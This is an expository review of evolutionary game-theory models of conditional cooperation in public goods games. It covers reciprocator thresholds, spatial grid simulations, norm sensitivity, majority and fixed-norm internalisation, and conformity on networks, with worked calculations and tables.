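Each contribution costs the contributor c and gives each of the n group members b/n. A reciprocator in a group with k reciprocators therefore earns kb/n − c in each round they contribute. Reciprocators contribute in all T rounds if k is at least Θ, and only in the first round otherwise.

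If groups form at random, a rare reciprocator almost always finds itself among defectors. It loses c − b/n in the first round and gains nothing later, however long the game lasts. To spread, reciprocators have to meet one another more often than chance would allow, as relatives who live near one another do. The condition is

Σ Pr(k)·v(k) > 0

where Pr(k) is the probability that a rare reciprocator's group contains k reciprocators, and v(k) is what it earns over the whole game. That is kb/n − c if k is below Θ and T times as much if k is at least Θ.

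Boyd and Richerson assumed that each of a reciprocator's companions is also a reciprocator with a fixed probability R, called relatedness, independently of the others. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, consider this unrealistic, because if one companion shares the trait through common ancestry, the others are more likely to share it too. In their model, bands form at random within larger language groups, and some language groups contain many more reciprocators than others. This leaves the average number of reciprocators in a band unchanged but makes bands with many of them more common.

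The next table applies the condition to reciprocators who require about a quarter of their group to contribute, with b = 4c. The relatedness values of 7% and 1% are genetic estimates for present-day foragers.

| Group | Rounds needed, independent companions, R = 7% | Rounds needed, language groups, R = 7% | Rounds needed, language groups, R = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 members, Θ = 3 | 11 | 7 | about 400 |
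| 40 members, Θ = 10 | about 18,700 | 56 | over 5 million |

With independent companions, a reciprocator in a group of 40 has on average fewer than three fellow reciprocators, and its group reaches the threshold about once in 800 times, compared with about once in 18 with language groups. As groups grow further, the number of rounds needed rises without limit under Boyd and Richerson's 1988 assumption, but levels off at about 160 under the newer one. Large groups are therefore a smaller obstacle than Boyd and Richerson calculated, provided that relatedness is high. If relatedness is 1%, reciprocity has practically no chance of spreading in groups of 40.

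The threshold matters even more than group size. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, derived an approximate formula for the number of rounds needed:

T > (loss / gain) × [(1 − θ)^−(1/R − 1) − 1]

Here θ is the threshold as a share of the group, the loss is what a lone reciprocator loses in the first round, and the gain is what a reciprocator earns per round when its group just reaches the threshold. With R at 7%, the factor in square brackets is 18 for a threshold of 20%, 887 for 40% and about 10,000 for 50%, so reciprocators who require a majority would need an implausibly long game.

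But tolerant reciprocators remain a minority, because defectors in successful groups enjoy the benefits without contributing. Stricter reciprocators could become common if they managed to spread while still rare. Schonmann and Boyd compare the tolerant outcome to public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. They contrast it with warfare among the Turkana of East Africa, in which nearly all men take part although no formal institution forces them. They suggest that conditional punishment explains such cases better, because a few people who punish defectors when enough others will join them can make everyone contribute.

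Even these results are a best case, because they assume that more cooperative groups can grow. If every group contributed equally to the next generation, no altruistic rule could spread.

### The best threshold in very long games

If a game goes on indefinitely, losses in the first round stop mattering. Eriksson and Lindgren (2004), in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, review what Molander proved about this case in 1992. Groups form at random, and everyone except the unconditional defectors starts by contributing. Players whose thresholds are not met then stop contributing, and this continues until the thresholds of all remaining contributors are met.

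At most one threshold can coexist stably with defectors. It is the smallest number of other contributors at which contributing gives a higher payoff than universal defection. For some payoffs, no such mixture exists, and the population can instead consist entirely of cooperators with various thresholds. These cooperators keep defectors out, but the proportions of the different thresholds are not stable.

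In the four-player linear game from the Zurich experiments, universal defection pays 20 tokens. A contributor earns 16 with one other contributor and 24 with two, so the best threshold is two others. The population settles at half threshold players and half defectors, and both earn 23 tokens a round on average:

| Threshold players among the other three | Probability | Threshold player earns | Defector earns |
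|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32 | 44 |

A newcomer that requires all three others to contribute would average only 21.5, because its refusal ends cooperation in groups with one defector. A newcomer that requires just one other to contribute does as well as the residents while rare. Once such players are common enough to share groups, pairs of them keep contributing alongside two defectors and earn 16 each.

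Larger groups do much worse. With ten players and the same marginal per-capita return, the best threshold is still two other cooperators, but the mixture contains only about 11% threshold players and earns less than 22 tokens a round, compared with 80 under full cooperation. Eriksson and Lindgren find that the share of threshold players falls roughly in inverse proportion to group size, but that frequent mutations can sustain more cooperation.

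In *Evolution of Conditional Cooperation*, Janssen (2022) likewise reports much less cooperation in larger groups. Agents in the model act on what they expect others to do. A defector reduces the public good and also lowers other members' expectations, which leads conditional cooperators to stop cooperating.

### Cautious cooperators on a grid

Cooperators can also meet one another because they are neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, simulated players on a square grid. Each player forms a group with its four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on those neighbours. A contributor adds 1 to a group's pool. The model multiplies the pool by r and divides it among all five members. The marginal per-capita return is therefore r/5, and the game is a social dilemma when r is between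 1 and 5.

There are six types of player. Defectors never contribute. The other five types are C0 to C4, and a player of type Ck contributes if at least k of the other members of its group are not defectors. C0 therefore always contributes, and C4 contributes only in groups without defectors.

The simulation repeatedly picks a player and one of its neighbours at random and adds up what each earns in its five groups. The neighbour then adopts the player's type with probability

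1 / (1 + e^((neighbour's earnings − player's earnings) / 0.5))

A player who earns 1 more than its neighbour passes on its type 88% of the time, and one who earns 1 less does so 12% of the time.

When only C0 and defectors are present, the cooperators die out at r = 3.748 or below. If a conditional type starts with a third of the grid, cooperation survives at lower values of r, and the more cautious the type, the lower r can be. With C4 present, defectors disappear even as r approaches 1.

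Szolnoki and Perc explain this by comparing two players on either side of a border. Suppose that cooperators of type Cj fill one side and defectors the other, and that the border is straight except for one step. The cooperator at the corner of the step belongs to five groups, which contain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cooperators. The groups of the defector next to it contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Cooperators contribute only in groups with at least j + 1 of them. With G as the group size, the two players earn the same when

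(r/G) × [(j+1) + … + G] − (G − j) = (r/G) × [(j+1) + … + (G−1)]

The left side is the cooperator's share of the pools minus the cost of contributing to G − j groups. The right side is the defector's share. The sums in square brackets differ only by their last term, G, which is worth r. So the two earn the same when

r = G − j

and the cooperators advance when r is higher.

| Type | Cooperator at the border earns | Defector at the border earns | Equal at |
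|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 3r − 5 | 2r | r = 5 |
| C1 | 2.8r − 4 | 1.8r | r = 4 |
| C2 | 2.4r − 3 | 1.4r | r = 3 |
| C3 | 1.8r − 2 | 0.8r | r = 2 |
| C4 | r − 1 | 0 | r = 1 |

The formula is approximate because a border can also move in other ways. For C0 it gives a limit of 5, well above the 3.748 in the simulations, but it ranks the types correctly.

A C4 player at the border contributes nothing in groups that contain a defector, but still earns from the fully cooperative group behind it. In simulations at r = 1.05, almost all C4 players were inactive at first. Contributions began inside clusters of C4 players, and the inactive players around these clusters kept defectors from benefiting. Pockets of defectors then shrank and disappeared. Selection is weak at this value of r because the cooperator at the step earns only 0.05 more than the defector, and so wins about 52% of comparisons.

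With all six types present at a low r, defectors first eliminated C0 to C3, which had been taking territory from C4. C4 then eliminated the defectors. At r = 4.5, all five cooperative types outlasted the defectors. Everyone then contributed, so all types earned the same, and chance decided which type took over. High thresholds thus have an advantage only while defectors are present. In a population where new defectors appear occasionally, thresholds could drift downwards between invasions.

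The grid and randomly formed groups favour different thresholds. At r = 2, a contributor breaks even once three of the five contribute, so Molander's result points to a threshold of two other contributors. On the grid, however, C2 declines at r = 2 because the defector at the step earns 2.8 and the cooperator earns 1.8.

### Willingness and conduct

C4 players respond to what their neighbours are willing to do, so they never have to wait for anyone to contribute. In a group of five C4 players, all contribute at once because each sees four willing partners.

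This works only if defectors cannot pass for cooperators. Suppose a defector could feign willingness without reducing its payoff, a risk that also arises among artificial agents. Four C4 players grouped with it would contribute. At r = 1.05, each would lose 0.16 and the defector would gain 0.84. If all defectors did this, C4 players would contribute in every group, as C0 players do, and would die out at the same values of r.

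Szolnoki and Perc also tried a stricter rule, under which a player counts only others who are no more cautious than itself. The outcome was the same, but this rule still requires players to observe each other's types directly.

Suppose instead that C4 players could see only past contributions and started by defecting. A group of five C4 players would never begin to cooperate, because each would be waiting for the other four. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* makes the same point about repeated games, noting that if everyone uses cautious strategies that begin with defection, nobody ever cooperates. As in Granovetter's cascades, someone has to contribute unconditionally first. Only C0 players would do so, and defectors wipe them out at low values of r.

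C4 players could instead start by contributing and stop wherever someone else did not, like Boyd and Richerson's reciprocators. Caution would then have a price. In the first round, the C4 player at the border would contribute to all five groups and earn 3r − 5, while the defector earned 2r. From the second round on, they would earn r − 1 and 0, as before. If players compare their earnings after T rounds and then start afresh, the cooperator comes out ahead when

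(r − 5) + (T − 1)(r − 1) > 0

The cautious type can still win when it reacts to conduct, but it needs a long game when r is near 1. The game must last more than 4 rounds at r = 2 and more than 80 at r = 1.05.

It also becomes vulnerable to mistakes. If one of five C4 players fails to contribute once, the other four stop in the next round, and nobody contributes after that. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2021) presents a strategy that avoids this problem. Like C4, it cooperates if everyone else did, but it also has rules for punishing defection, accepting punishment for its own mistakes and restoring cooperation when there is a chance. These rules require a player to remember the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is nine rounds in a group of five.

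C4's victory also depends on the grid. Szolnoki and Perc argue that if groups formed at random, C4 players would almost always meet a defector and never contribute. This is true while C4 players are rare, but under the model's rules they would never earn less than defectors once the other types were gone. If a share p of the population were C4 and the rest defectors, C4 players would earn p⁴(r − 1) per group on average and defectors nothing. With p at 10% and r at 1.05, that is 0.000005, too little to outweigh chance except in enormous populations. The grid lets C4 players form clusters, which gives them a much larger advantage early on. Szolnoki and Perc expect the same on other networks with lasting ties, but warn that frequent changes of partner might prevent it.

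### Sensitivity to a norm

The models so far give each agent a threshold without explaining where it comes from. Spichtig and Traxler (2007), in *Social norms and the evolution of conditional cooperation*, derive thresholds from how much people mind breaking a norm. In their model of a large society, contributing costs c. Free riders escape this cost but suffer a sanction s(n), which becomes weaker as the share of free riders n rises. The sanction can be other people's disapproval or the free rider's own guilt. A person with norm sensitivity θ contributes if

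θ × s(n) > c

Suppose that c is 1 and s(n) is 2 × (1 − n). Someone with a sensitivity of 5 contributes when more than 10% of the others do, and someone with a sensitivity of 1 contributes when more than half do. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.5 or less never contributes. People who face the same norm therefore have different thresholds, and the same society can settle at a high or a low level of cooperation.

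Norm sensitivity evolves as people imitate those with higher social status. Contributing lowers a person's status by c and free riding lowers it by s(n), whatever their sensitivity. If a society always faces the same level of cooperation, it ends up in a state where either everyone or nobody contributes. Contributors and free riders have equal status only when s(n) = c. From that point, a few extra free riders weaken the sanction, which makes free riding more attractive, and norm sensitivity declines until nobody contributes. A few extra contributors have the opposite effect.

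Conditional cooperators outcompete people who always or never contribute when the sanction for free riding varies with how many others contribute. Suppose contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1, and the sanction lowers a free rider's payoff by 1.8 when most people contribute and by 0.4 when most do not. If both situations are equally common, people who always contribute lose 1 on average and people who never do lose 1.1. Conditional cooperators lose only 0.7, because they contribute in the first situation and free ride in the second.

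This explains why thresholds might persist but does little to explain their exact level. If 90% contribute in good times and 20% in bad times, people with thresholds of 30% and 80% behave identically and have the same status. Spichtig and Traxler also could not prove in general that this outcome is stable, though a population with high average sensitivity was always stable in their simulations.

A more serious limitation is that the model assumes sanctions without explaining why anyone would impose them when doing so lowers their own payoff. It is also unclear why guilt, which other people may never notice, should lower a free rider's status.

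### Matching rates

Selection can also act on how closely people match one another's contributions. *On the evolution of conditional cooperation* (Guttman, 2013) models people who inherit a matching rate, the amount they add for each unit that others contribute. Groups form at random, and people who earn more have more offspring. The only evolutionarily stable rate in this model is 1, whatever the group size, and it leads to an efficient level of the public good.

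The linear game shows why exact matching makes contributions efficient. If one of four players gives an extra token and the other three each match it, the pool grows by four tokens and returns 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to the first player. A single token is also worth 1.6 to the whole group, so what is best for the player is best for the group. At a matching rate of one half, the player would get back exactly the token given, and at lower rates contributing would lose money.

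Like C4's victory, Guttman's result assumes that people cannot hide their type, since everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Otherwise, a free rider could benefit from contributions by others who mistakenly expected the free rider to match them. The model also assumes that each unit of one good, usually money, is always worth the same to a person.

The prediction doesn't fit the laboratory evidence well, because many people only partly match others' contributions. *Super-Additive Cooperation* also gives a theoretical reason to doubt it, finding that repeated interaction does not reliably sustain cooperation when players can vary their contributions continuously, because a form of reciprocity that most models exclude undermines cooperation.

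## Agents that internalise what the majority does

The threshold cooperators in the previous models keep the same rule all their lives. In the simulations by Odouard and colleagues, majority internalisers become willing to lose more by cooperating the longer most of their group cooperates. This matters most when they are unlikely to be seen. The simulated groups punish defectors but fail to observe half of all actions. The simulations test whether internalisers can make up for the missing punishment, and whether they survive when they start out rare.

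### When an agent contributes

Each agent either contributes, at a cost of c, or defects. A contribution adds b to the group's pool, which the group divides equally among all members except those it saw defecting. Losing this share is the only punishment, and it costs the rest of the group nothing. Without this punishment, the game would be an ordinary linear public goods game. In a group of 35 with b = 3.5c, an agent would then get back only 0.1c from its own contribution.

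Before deciding, each agent learns how likely it is to be observed in that round. This chance is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. The agent contributes if

p_obs·b̄ ≥ (1 − π)c

where p_obs is its chance of being observed, b̄ is the share that each eligible member received from the pool in the last round, and π is the agent's propensity to cooperate. The left side is what the agent expects to lose by defecting, since it forfeits its share if the group sees it. The right side is the cost of contributing, discounted according to π.

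An agent with π = 0 applies no discount, so it does whatever pays best. An agent with π = 1 always contributes, and one with a strongly negative π never does. All agents also make mistakes, doing the opposite of what the rule prescribes 5% of the time. If b̄ is 2c, the rule gives these results, leaving mistakes aside:

| π | Lowest chance of being seen at which the agent contributes | Share of rounds in which it contributes |
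|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Even an agent that cares only about its payoff is a conditional cooperator here, because b̄ rises with the number of contributors. Its threshold changes from round to round, since when it is unlikely to be seen, it contributes only if more of the others do.

The gap in punishment comes more from agents knowing when they are likely to be unobserved than from the number of unobserved actions. If every agent always had a 50% chance of being seen, payoff-maximisers would all contribute as long as b̄ was at least 2c. With b = 3.25c, a fully cooperative group easily meets this condition, even though it still misses half of all defections. When the chance varies and agents know it, they can defect in the rounds when they probably won't be seen.

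### Learning from the group

After each round, a majority internaliser checks whether most of the other agents in its group contributed. If they did, its propensity becomes

(1 − l)π + l

and otherwise

(1 − l)π

where l is the learning rate. These formulas move π part of the way towards 1 or towards 0. With a learning rate of one half, an internaliser that starts at π = 0 reaches 0.5 after one round of majority cooperation, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. If b̄ stays at 2c, the chance of being seen at which it contributes falls from 50% to 25%, then 12.5%, then about 6%. Once most of the group defects, π halves in every round.

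Odouard and colleagues define internalisation as following the majority even at one's own expense, but their simulated agents accept a lower payoff only to cooperate. In a group of defectors, π falls to 0, where an agent chooses the action with the highest payoff. π would have to be negative for an agent to defect even when contributing had a higher payoff.

Two other kinds of agent compete with the internalisers. Static agents keep the same π for life. Selfish learners compare their latest payoff and π with running averages of both, and move π in the direction that has coincided with higher payoffs.

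### A round of the simulation

The simulation has an abstract version and a spatial one, which the paper calls naturalistic. The abstract version has 60 groups of 35 agents and runs for 15,000 rounds. In each round:

1. Every agent contributes or defects.
2. Each group divides its pool among the members it did not see defecting.
3. Groups pair up, and with a probability of 1 in 13 a pair fights. The winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself.
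4. Some agents swap places with agents from other groups. At the usual setting, about half of all agents die in a group they were not born in.
5. In each group, 70% of agents survive, and offspring of group members replace the rest. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to survive and reproduce.

A group whose average payoff is w₁ beats one whose average is w₂ with probability w₁ / (w₁ + w₂). Agents also receive a fixed income of c in every round. With b = 3.5c, each member of a fully cooperative group earns 3.5c and each member of a group without contributors earns c, so the cooperative group wins 78% of fights between them. Within a group, defectors do better than contributors when they go unseen, but cooperative groups spread at the expense of others.

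In the spatial version, groups live on a grid of 100 squares and compete for food instead of fighting. Agents look for food on their home square or a neighbouring one, and each gets less when a square is crowded. They die if they don't have enough resources to stay alive, and reproduce if they have enough to do that as well. Successful groups therefore grow, and when enough of a group's members gather on another square, they found a new group there. An agent can migrate only to a group whose square it is visiting. Internalisers also learn much more slowly, at a rate of 1/20, so they need 14 rounds of majority cooperation to raise π from 0 to above one half.

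In both versions, internalisers start at 2% of the population. The rest are static agents and selfish learners in equal numbers, with values of π spread evenly between −1 and 1. Agents with values far from zero soon die out, which leaves mostly payoff-maximisers.

In the control condition, unconditional cooperators replace the internalisers, both in the initial 2% and among later mutants. The comparison therefore shows the effect of having internalisers instead of unconditional cooperators, which bear the full cost of contributing even when nobody else does.

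### How internalisation and punishment support each other

A defector loses little by being excluded from the pool when hardly anyone contributes to it. When many agents contribute, the threat of exclusion deters payoff-maximisers in rounds when they are likely to be seen. Internalisers in a cooperative group also contribute when they are unlikely to be seen. Their contributions enlarge the pool, so any agent caught defecting loses more, and agents that have internalised nothing then contribute more often too.

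A rough calculation shows how strong this indirect effect can be. Take a large group of payoff-maximisers and ignore births, deaths and competition between groups. Let θ be c/b̄, the chance of being seen at which these agents start to contribute. Allowing for mistakes, a share 0.95 − 0.9θ of the group contributes, and the group catches a share 0.025 + 0.45θ² defecting. The next share of the pool is therefore

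b̄ = b × (0.95 − 0.9θ) / (0.975 − 0.45θ²)

Cooperation holds steady if this b̄ gives the same θ. The next table shows the highest level of cooperation that can persist, first for payoff-maximisers alone and then for a group in which a tenth of the agents are internalisers whose π has reached 1.

| b | Payoff-maximisers alone | With 10% internalisers: whole group | With 10% internalisers: other agents |
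|---|---|---|---|
| 3c | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3.25c | 5% | 56% | 51% |
| 3.5c | 52% | 61% | 57% |
| 4c | 62% | 67% | 64% |

At b = 3.25c, payoff-maximisers on their own end up contributing only by mistake. With one internaliser for every nine payoff-maximisers, about half of the payoff-maximisers contribute, although their rule has not changed. At b = 3c, the internalisers could support 47% cooperation, but that is less than a majority, so they would lose their propensity to cooperate and the group would fall back to 5%. At b = 4c, the group cooperates well without internalisers.

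Internalisers can also protect a group against bad luck. At b = 3.5c, payoff-maximisers reach 52% contribution only if more than about 28% of the group already contributes, and below this tipping point they fall to 5%. If 10% of the group always contributes, the tipping point drops to about 19%. This protection is brief, though, because internalisers start to lose their propensity to cooperate as soon as less than half of the group contributes.

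In a group of 35, the state at 3.25c would be fragile because the number of contributors would fall below half by chance alone in about a quarter of all rounds, and the internalisers' propensity to cooperate would drop each time.

The indirect effect also depends on the kind of punishment. If the group fined every defector it observed a fixed amount, payoff-maximisers would contribute whenever p_obs times the fine was at least c, whatever the internalisers did. Internalisers would then add only their own contributions.

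### How much cooperation the internalisers added

The simulations show a similar pattern. At low values of b, cooperation stayed near the 5% error rate with or without internalisers, and at high values it was common either way. Internalisers made a significant difference at b between 3.25c and 3.5c in the abstract version, and between 3c and 3.5c in the spatial one. In most of these conditions, they at least doubled the amount by which cooperation exceeded the error rate. For example, if 15% of agents cooperated without internalisers, at least 25% did with them.

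Internalisers made up only about 10% of the population at the ratios where they helped most, and other agents accounted for most of the extra cooperation. In the spatial version at b = 3c, internalisers cooperated less than the other agents, yet the population as a whole cooperated more than in the control condition. In the abstract version, internalisers always cooperated more on average than the other agents.

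Internalisers also made cooperation less sensitive to migration, which normally weakens competition between groups by making them more alike. In the spatial version, cooperation fell less steeply as migration increased, and in the abstract version it did not fall at all.

### Polarising groups

Odouard and colleagues attribute these results to three effects, which they call polarising, catalysing and stabilising. Polarising is the basis of the other two. Suppose 60% of one group cooperates and 40% of another. Internalisers in the first group become more willing to contribute and those in the second become less willing, so the groups' cooperation rates move further apart. In the simulations, groups with many internalisers tended to have either very high or very low cooperation. On average they cooperated no more than other groups, and slightly less in the spatial version. But larger differences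 between groups strengthen group selection, because a very cooperative group has a clear advantage over its rivals.

Catalysing means helping cooperation recover when it is very low everywhere. In the spatial version at b = 3.25c, low cooperation sometimes lasted for thousands of rounds. Of all the rounds in periods of low cooperation, 33% belonged to periods longer than 3,000 rounds without internalisers, compared with 3% with them. After especially long or deep periods of low cooperation, internalisers were often the first to exceed their own average level of cooperation. Cooperation then typically spread from them to the other agents.

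The proposed explanation is that only a few groups happen to cross the halfway mark. Internalisers raise cooperation in these groups further, and the groups then spread across the grid. But in the abstract version, internalisers did not prevent very long periods of low cooperation. Odouard and colleagues suggest this is because migrants there can come from anywhere, so differences between groups disappear quickly, whereas on the grid only neighbours mix. They did not test this by changing only the migration pattern.

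The evidence that internalisers stabilise cooperation is strong in both versions. In the abstract version, groups in which most agents cooperated stayed that way from one step to the next 96% of the time if more than 20% of their members were internalisers, but only 76% if fewer were. If each step were independent, cooperation would last 25 steps on average in the first group and about four in the second.

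A regression of each group's cooperation on its level five rounds earlier supports the same conclusion. The slope was 0.97 with many internalisers and 0.91 with few. (The caption of the paper's graph reverses these numbers, but only the order given here fits the text and the calculation that follows from it.) Under the fitted lines, full cooperation would take 82 five-round steps to fall below one half with many internalisers, and eight steps with few.

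These comparisons between groups do not fully isolate the effect of internalisers, because internalisers were not randomly assigned to groups. When polarised groups are cooperative, their cooperation rate is often far above 50%, so it has further to fall before they count as uncooperative. The number of internalisers in a group also depends on its past cooperation. The comparison with the control condition avoids these problems and shows that periods of high cooperation lasted longer when the population included internalisers. An experiment that changed the number of internalisers in randomly chosen groups would test more directly whether internalisers sustain cooperation.

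### Why internalisers stay rare

In a cooperative group, agents that internalise cooperation earn less than payoff-maximisers. Suppose b̄ is 2c and everyone has the fixed income of c. The internaliser always contributes and earns 2c a round. The payoff-maximiser contributes only when its chance of being seen is at least 50%, and earns 2.25c on average. The internaliser therefore earns 11% less and has fewer offspring. In an uncooperative group, π falls to 0, so the two behave alike and earn the same.

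Internalisers can therefore become numerous only when they do little good. At b = 3c in the abstract version, they made up about a third of the population but had mostly learned to defect. At higher ratios of b to c, they cooperated more and became rarer, until they almost disappeared.

One in a hundred offspring receives a random learning style, and internalisation is one of three. If the three styles were equally successful, mutation alone would eventually give each of them a third of the population on average. Even a one-third share is therefore no sign that selection favours internalisers, and a share of 10% means that selection is working against them. Internalisers can die out in the simulations, but mutation keeps reintroducing them, so the simulations cannot show that the trait would last without mutation.

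The cost of cooperating and the effect on other agents together produce cycles:

1. While cooperation is low, internalisers pay no penalty, and their numbers can grow by chance.
2. Some groups pass 50% cooperation, their internalisers start contributing even when unlikely to be seen, and these groups win out over others.
3. The fuller pools make defection riskier, so payoff-maximisers contribute more as well.
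4. The internalisers now earn less than the payoff-maximisers around them, and their numbers fall.
5. Cooperation among the remaining agents lasts for a while, because their own contributions keep the pools full, but eventually it declines and internalisers can increase again.

The internalisers' periods of high cooperation were shorter than everyone else's because the most cooperative internalisers die out first, while the payoff-maximisers they have drawn into cooperating carry on. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, fixed-norm internalisers instead settle at a fairly stable share of the population.

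Odouard and colleagues compare the effect of internalisers to that of a conscience, which keeps people honest when nobody is looking. In these simulations, though, an agent's conscience fades within a few rounds if its neighbours stop cooperating, and agents without a conscience usually have more offspring.

### When the majority defects

An agent that internalises what the majority does can internalise defection. In the simulations, groups with more than 20% internalisers were somewhat less likely than others to move from low to high cooperation. Internalisers help restart cooperation only across the whole population, where a few groups exceed 50% cooperation by chance and then spread. In a single isolated group, they would more often prolong defection.

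Kido and Takezawa model a conformist that gives up income to follow the majority in either direction. If an agent is not influenced by any outside norm and gives a weight of α to conformity, it cooperates when

(1 − α) × (payoff gained by cooperating) + α × (2X − 1) > 0

where X is the share of the other members who cooperate. With α at 0.3, the agent accepts a loss of up to 0.43 to cooperate if everyone else does, but only 0.09 if 60% do. If nobody else cooperates, it defects even when cooperating would earn it up to 0.43 more, for instance because defectors face punishment. Punishment that is strong enough to change a payoff-maximiser's behaviour can therefore fail with a conformist.

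In Kido and Takezawa's simulations, which also include competition between groups, conformity stayed close to zero if it started there. It became important only when agents began with a fairly strong tendency to conform, about 0.3 on average. Such a tendency could have evolved for other reasons, since copying the majority often helps in finding food or avoiding danger. When agents started with this tendency and no outside norm favoured cooperation, about 60% ended up cooperating.

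That result depends on each generation's initial behaviour. In the main simulations this was random, so some groups began with a cooperative majority by chance. When children copied their parents' behaviour instead, conformity kept groups so uniform that cooperation could not emerge once defection was established.

### Conformity without competing groups

Odouard's internalisers depend on cooperative groups replacing or outgrowing others, and on groups punishing at least some defectors. Lehmann and Feldman, whose model had no such punishment and reshuffled all groups every generation, found that conformity generally did not promote cooperation. *Why humans might help strangers* likewise cites models in which a tendency to conform undermines helping. Conformity can have this effect because copying the majority works against any behaviour that is still rare, as cooperation is at the start.

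Researchers disagree about how well these assumptions describe people. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) accepts that cultural groups compete but questions whether this competition depends on conformity. In Smith's view, people seem to evaluate norms and shape them to their own advantage rather than adopt them without question. If so, they would resemble payoff-maximisers more than internalisers.

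Conformity can sometimes help even without competition between groups, if agents interact only with their neighbours. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, simulated 1,000 agents with about four neighbours each. As on Szolnoki and Perc's grid, agents play in overlapping groups and r is the factor that multiplies each pool, but these agents have no thresholds. In each round, an agent looks at a random neighbour and copies its behaviour with probability

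α × (payoff advantage) + (1 − α) × (share of the neighbourhood that acts like that neighbour)

The payoff advantage is the neighbour's lead divided by the largest possible lead, or zero if the neighbour earns less. The neighbourhood includes the agent itself. A low α means strong conformity.

When the agents formed a ring and cared only about payoffs, a few defectors always survived at r = 4 and above. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns more than any of them, so it has no reason to copy them. If conformity has a weight of 10%, the defector copies a cooperator with a probability of 8% in each round, because four of the five agents in its neighbourhood cooperate. Weak conformity was therefore enough to make everyone cooperate. At r = 2 or below, cooperation died out with or without conformity.

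On a network in which a few agents have very many neighbours, conformity had the opposite effect. These hubs take part in many games, so a cooperative hub earns far more than its neighbours. If only payoffs count, the hub rarely copies its neighbours, but they copy it, and cooperation spreads. Conformity makes the hub more likely to copy defectors. If 40% of its neighbourhood defects and it weighs payoffs and conformity equally, it copies a defecting neighbour 20% of the time it looks at one, however little that neighbour earns. When the agents' weights were spread evenly between payoffs and conformity, cooperation at r = 3 was much lower than without conformity, and it caught up only at r = 5.

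On a third kind of network, a ring with a few random long-distance links, conformity hardly changed the average level of cooperation.

When conformity was very strong, the return on cooperation, r, had little effect on the outcome in the network with hubs. At r = 3 and above, about half of the simulations ended in full cooperation and half in full defection. Some also ended in full cooperation at r = 2 or below, where payoff-driven agents had always ended up defecting. These results concern conformity rather than internalisation, because Manfredi and colleagues' agents copy others without acquiring a lasting disposition, and all their actions are observed. But an internaliser also takes its norm from the agents around it, so a well-connected one could lose a cooperative norm in the same way.

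## Agents that internalise a fixed norm

Agents that have internalised a fixed norm, unlike majority internalisers, still value contributing when most of their group defects. Most later work extends Gavrilets and Richerson's model of such agents.

### Weighing a norm against money

An agent in this model chooses whichever action gives the higher value of

(1 − η) × material payoff + η·v·x

where x is 1 if the agent contributes and 0 if it does not, v is the value that the norm places on contributing, and η, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent has internalised the norm. At η = 0 only money counts, and at η = 1 only the norm does.

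In the linear game, contributing all 20 tokens has a net cost of 12 tokens, so an agent contributes if η is above 12 / (12 + v). If v is 20 tokens, the cut-off is 0.375. Agents above it are committed cooperators and agents below it are free riders, so no agent's decision depends on what the others contribute. Punishment lowers the cut-off. If a free rider expects to lose 6 tokens in fines, the net cost of contributing falls to 6 tokens and the cut-off falls to about 0.23.

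Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved in both kinds of collective action they studied, which NIMBioS, the institute where Gavrilets worked, calls "us-vs.-nature" and "us-vs.-them". In the first kind, such as defence against predators, a group's success depends only on its own effort. In the second, groups compete, so success also depends on how hard the other groups try.

Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, use the same formula with similar settings. Internalisation has to evolve from a low level in their model, since η starts below 0.05 and offspring inherit it unchanged except by mutation. Material payoffs count towards reproduction, but satisfaction from following the norm does not. New groups descend from old ones in proportion to the old groups' collective effort.

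This example uses groups of eight in which four members contribute on average, and it leaves out the fights over resources that Lozano and colleagues added. A free rider in an average group has a fitness of 1.9. If it starts contributing, its group becomes 25% more likely to found each new group, but its own fitness falls to 1.15. Unless competition between groups is very strong, the free riders' descendants will take over. A fine of more than 0.75 on free riders would give contributing the higher fitness.

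This helps explain the main result of the 2017 simulations, that internalisation evolved much more easily and changed behaviour more when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting only participation was not effective. Kido and Takezawa also found that norms that put punishment ahead of cooperation favour internalisation.

Punishers bear a cost too, but it can be small. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, puts it at q/p times the cost of cooperating, where q is the share of the group that free rides and p is the share that punishes. If half the group punishes and 5% free ride, punishing costs a tenth as much as cooperating. If 5% punish and 95% free ride, it costs 19 times as much. Punishment therefore costs little only once cooperation is common.

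Most agents in the 2017 simulations ended up with intermediate values of η. One small minority would sacrifice anything for the group, and another ignored the norm completely. An intermediate value makes sense because an agent just above the cut-off already contributes, and a higher η changes its behaviour only when costs rise. The level of η probably also stays steady because the norm is fixed, so the norm's value to the agent does not depend on what the majority does.

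Internalisation can also fail when a few agents take most of what the group produces. In Lozano and colleagues' model, pairs of agents fight after each collective action. The higher-ranked one wins 90% of the time and takes the loser's share. When ranks could rise and fall without limit, about half of the agents contributed and the other half lived off their contributions. Few agents internalised the norm, because those who might have gained from doing so rarely reproduced. When the simulation limited differences in rank, internalisation became substantial and supported widespread cooperation, even without punishment.

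### Costly norms that come with useful ones

Gintis explains why people might have a capacity to internalise norms that disadvantage them. Many norms, such as good hygiene, planning ahead and controlling one's temper, benefit the people who hold them. If people internalise all norms through the same capacity, a norm that disadvantages its holders can spread along with the beneficial ones.

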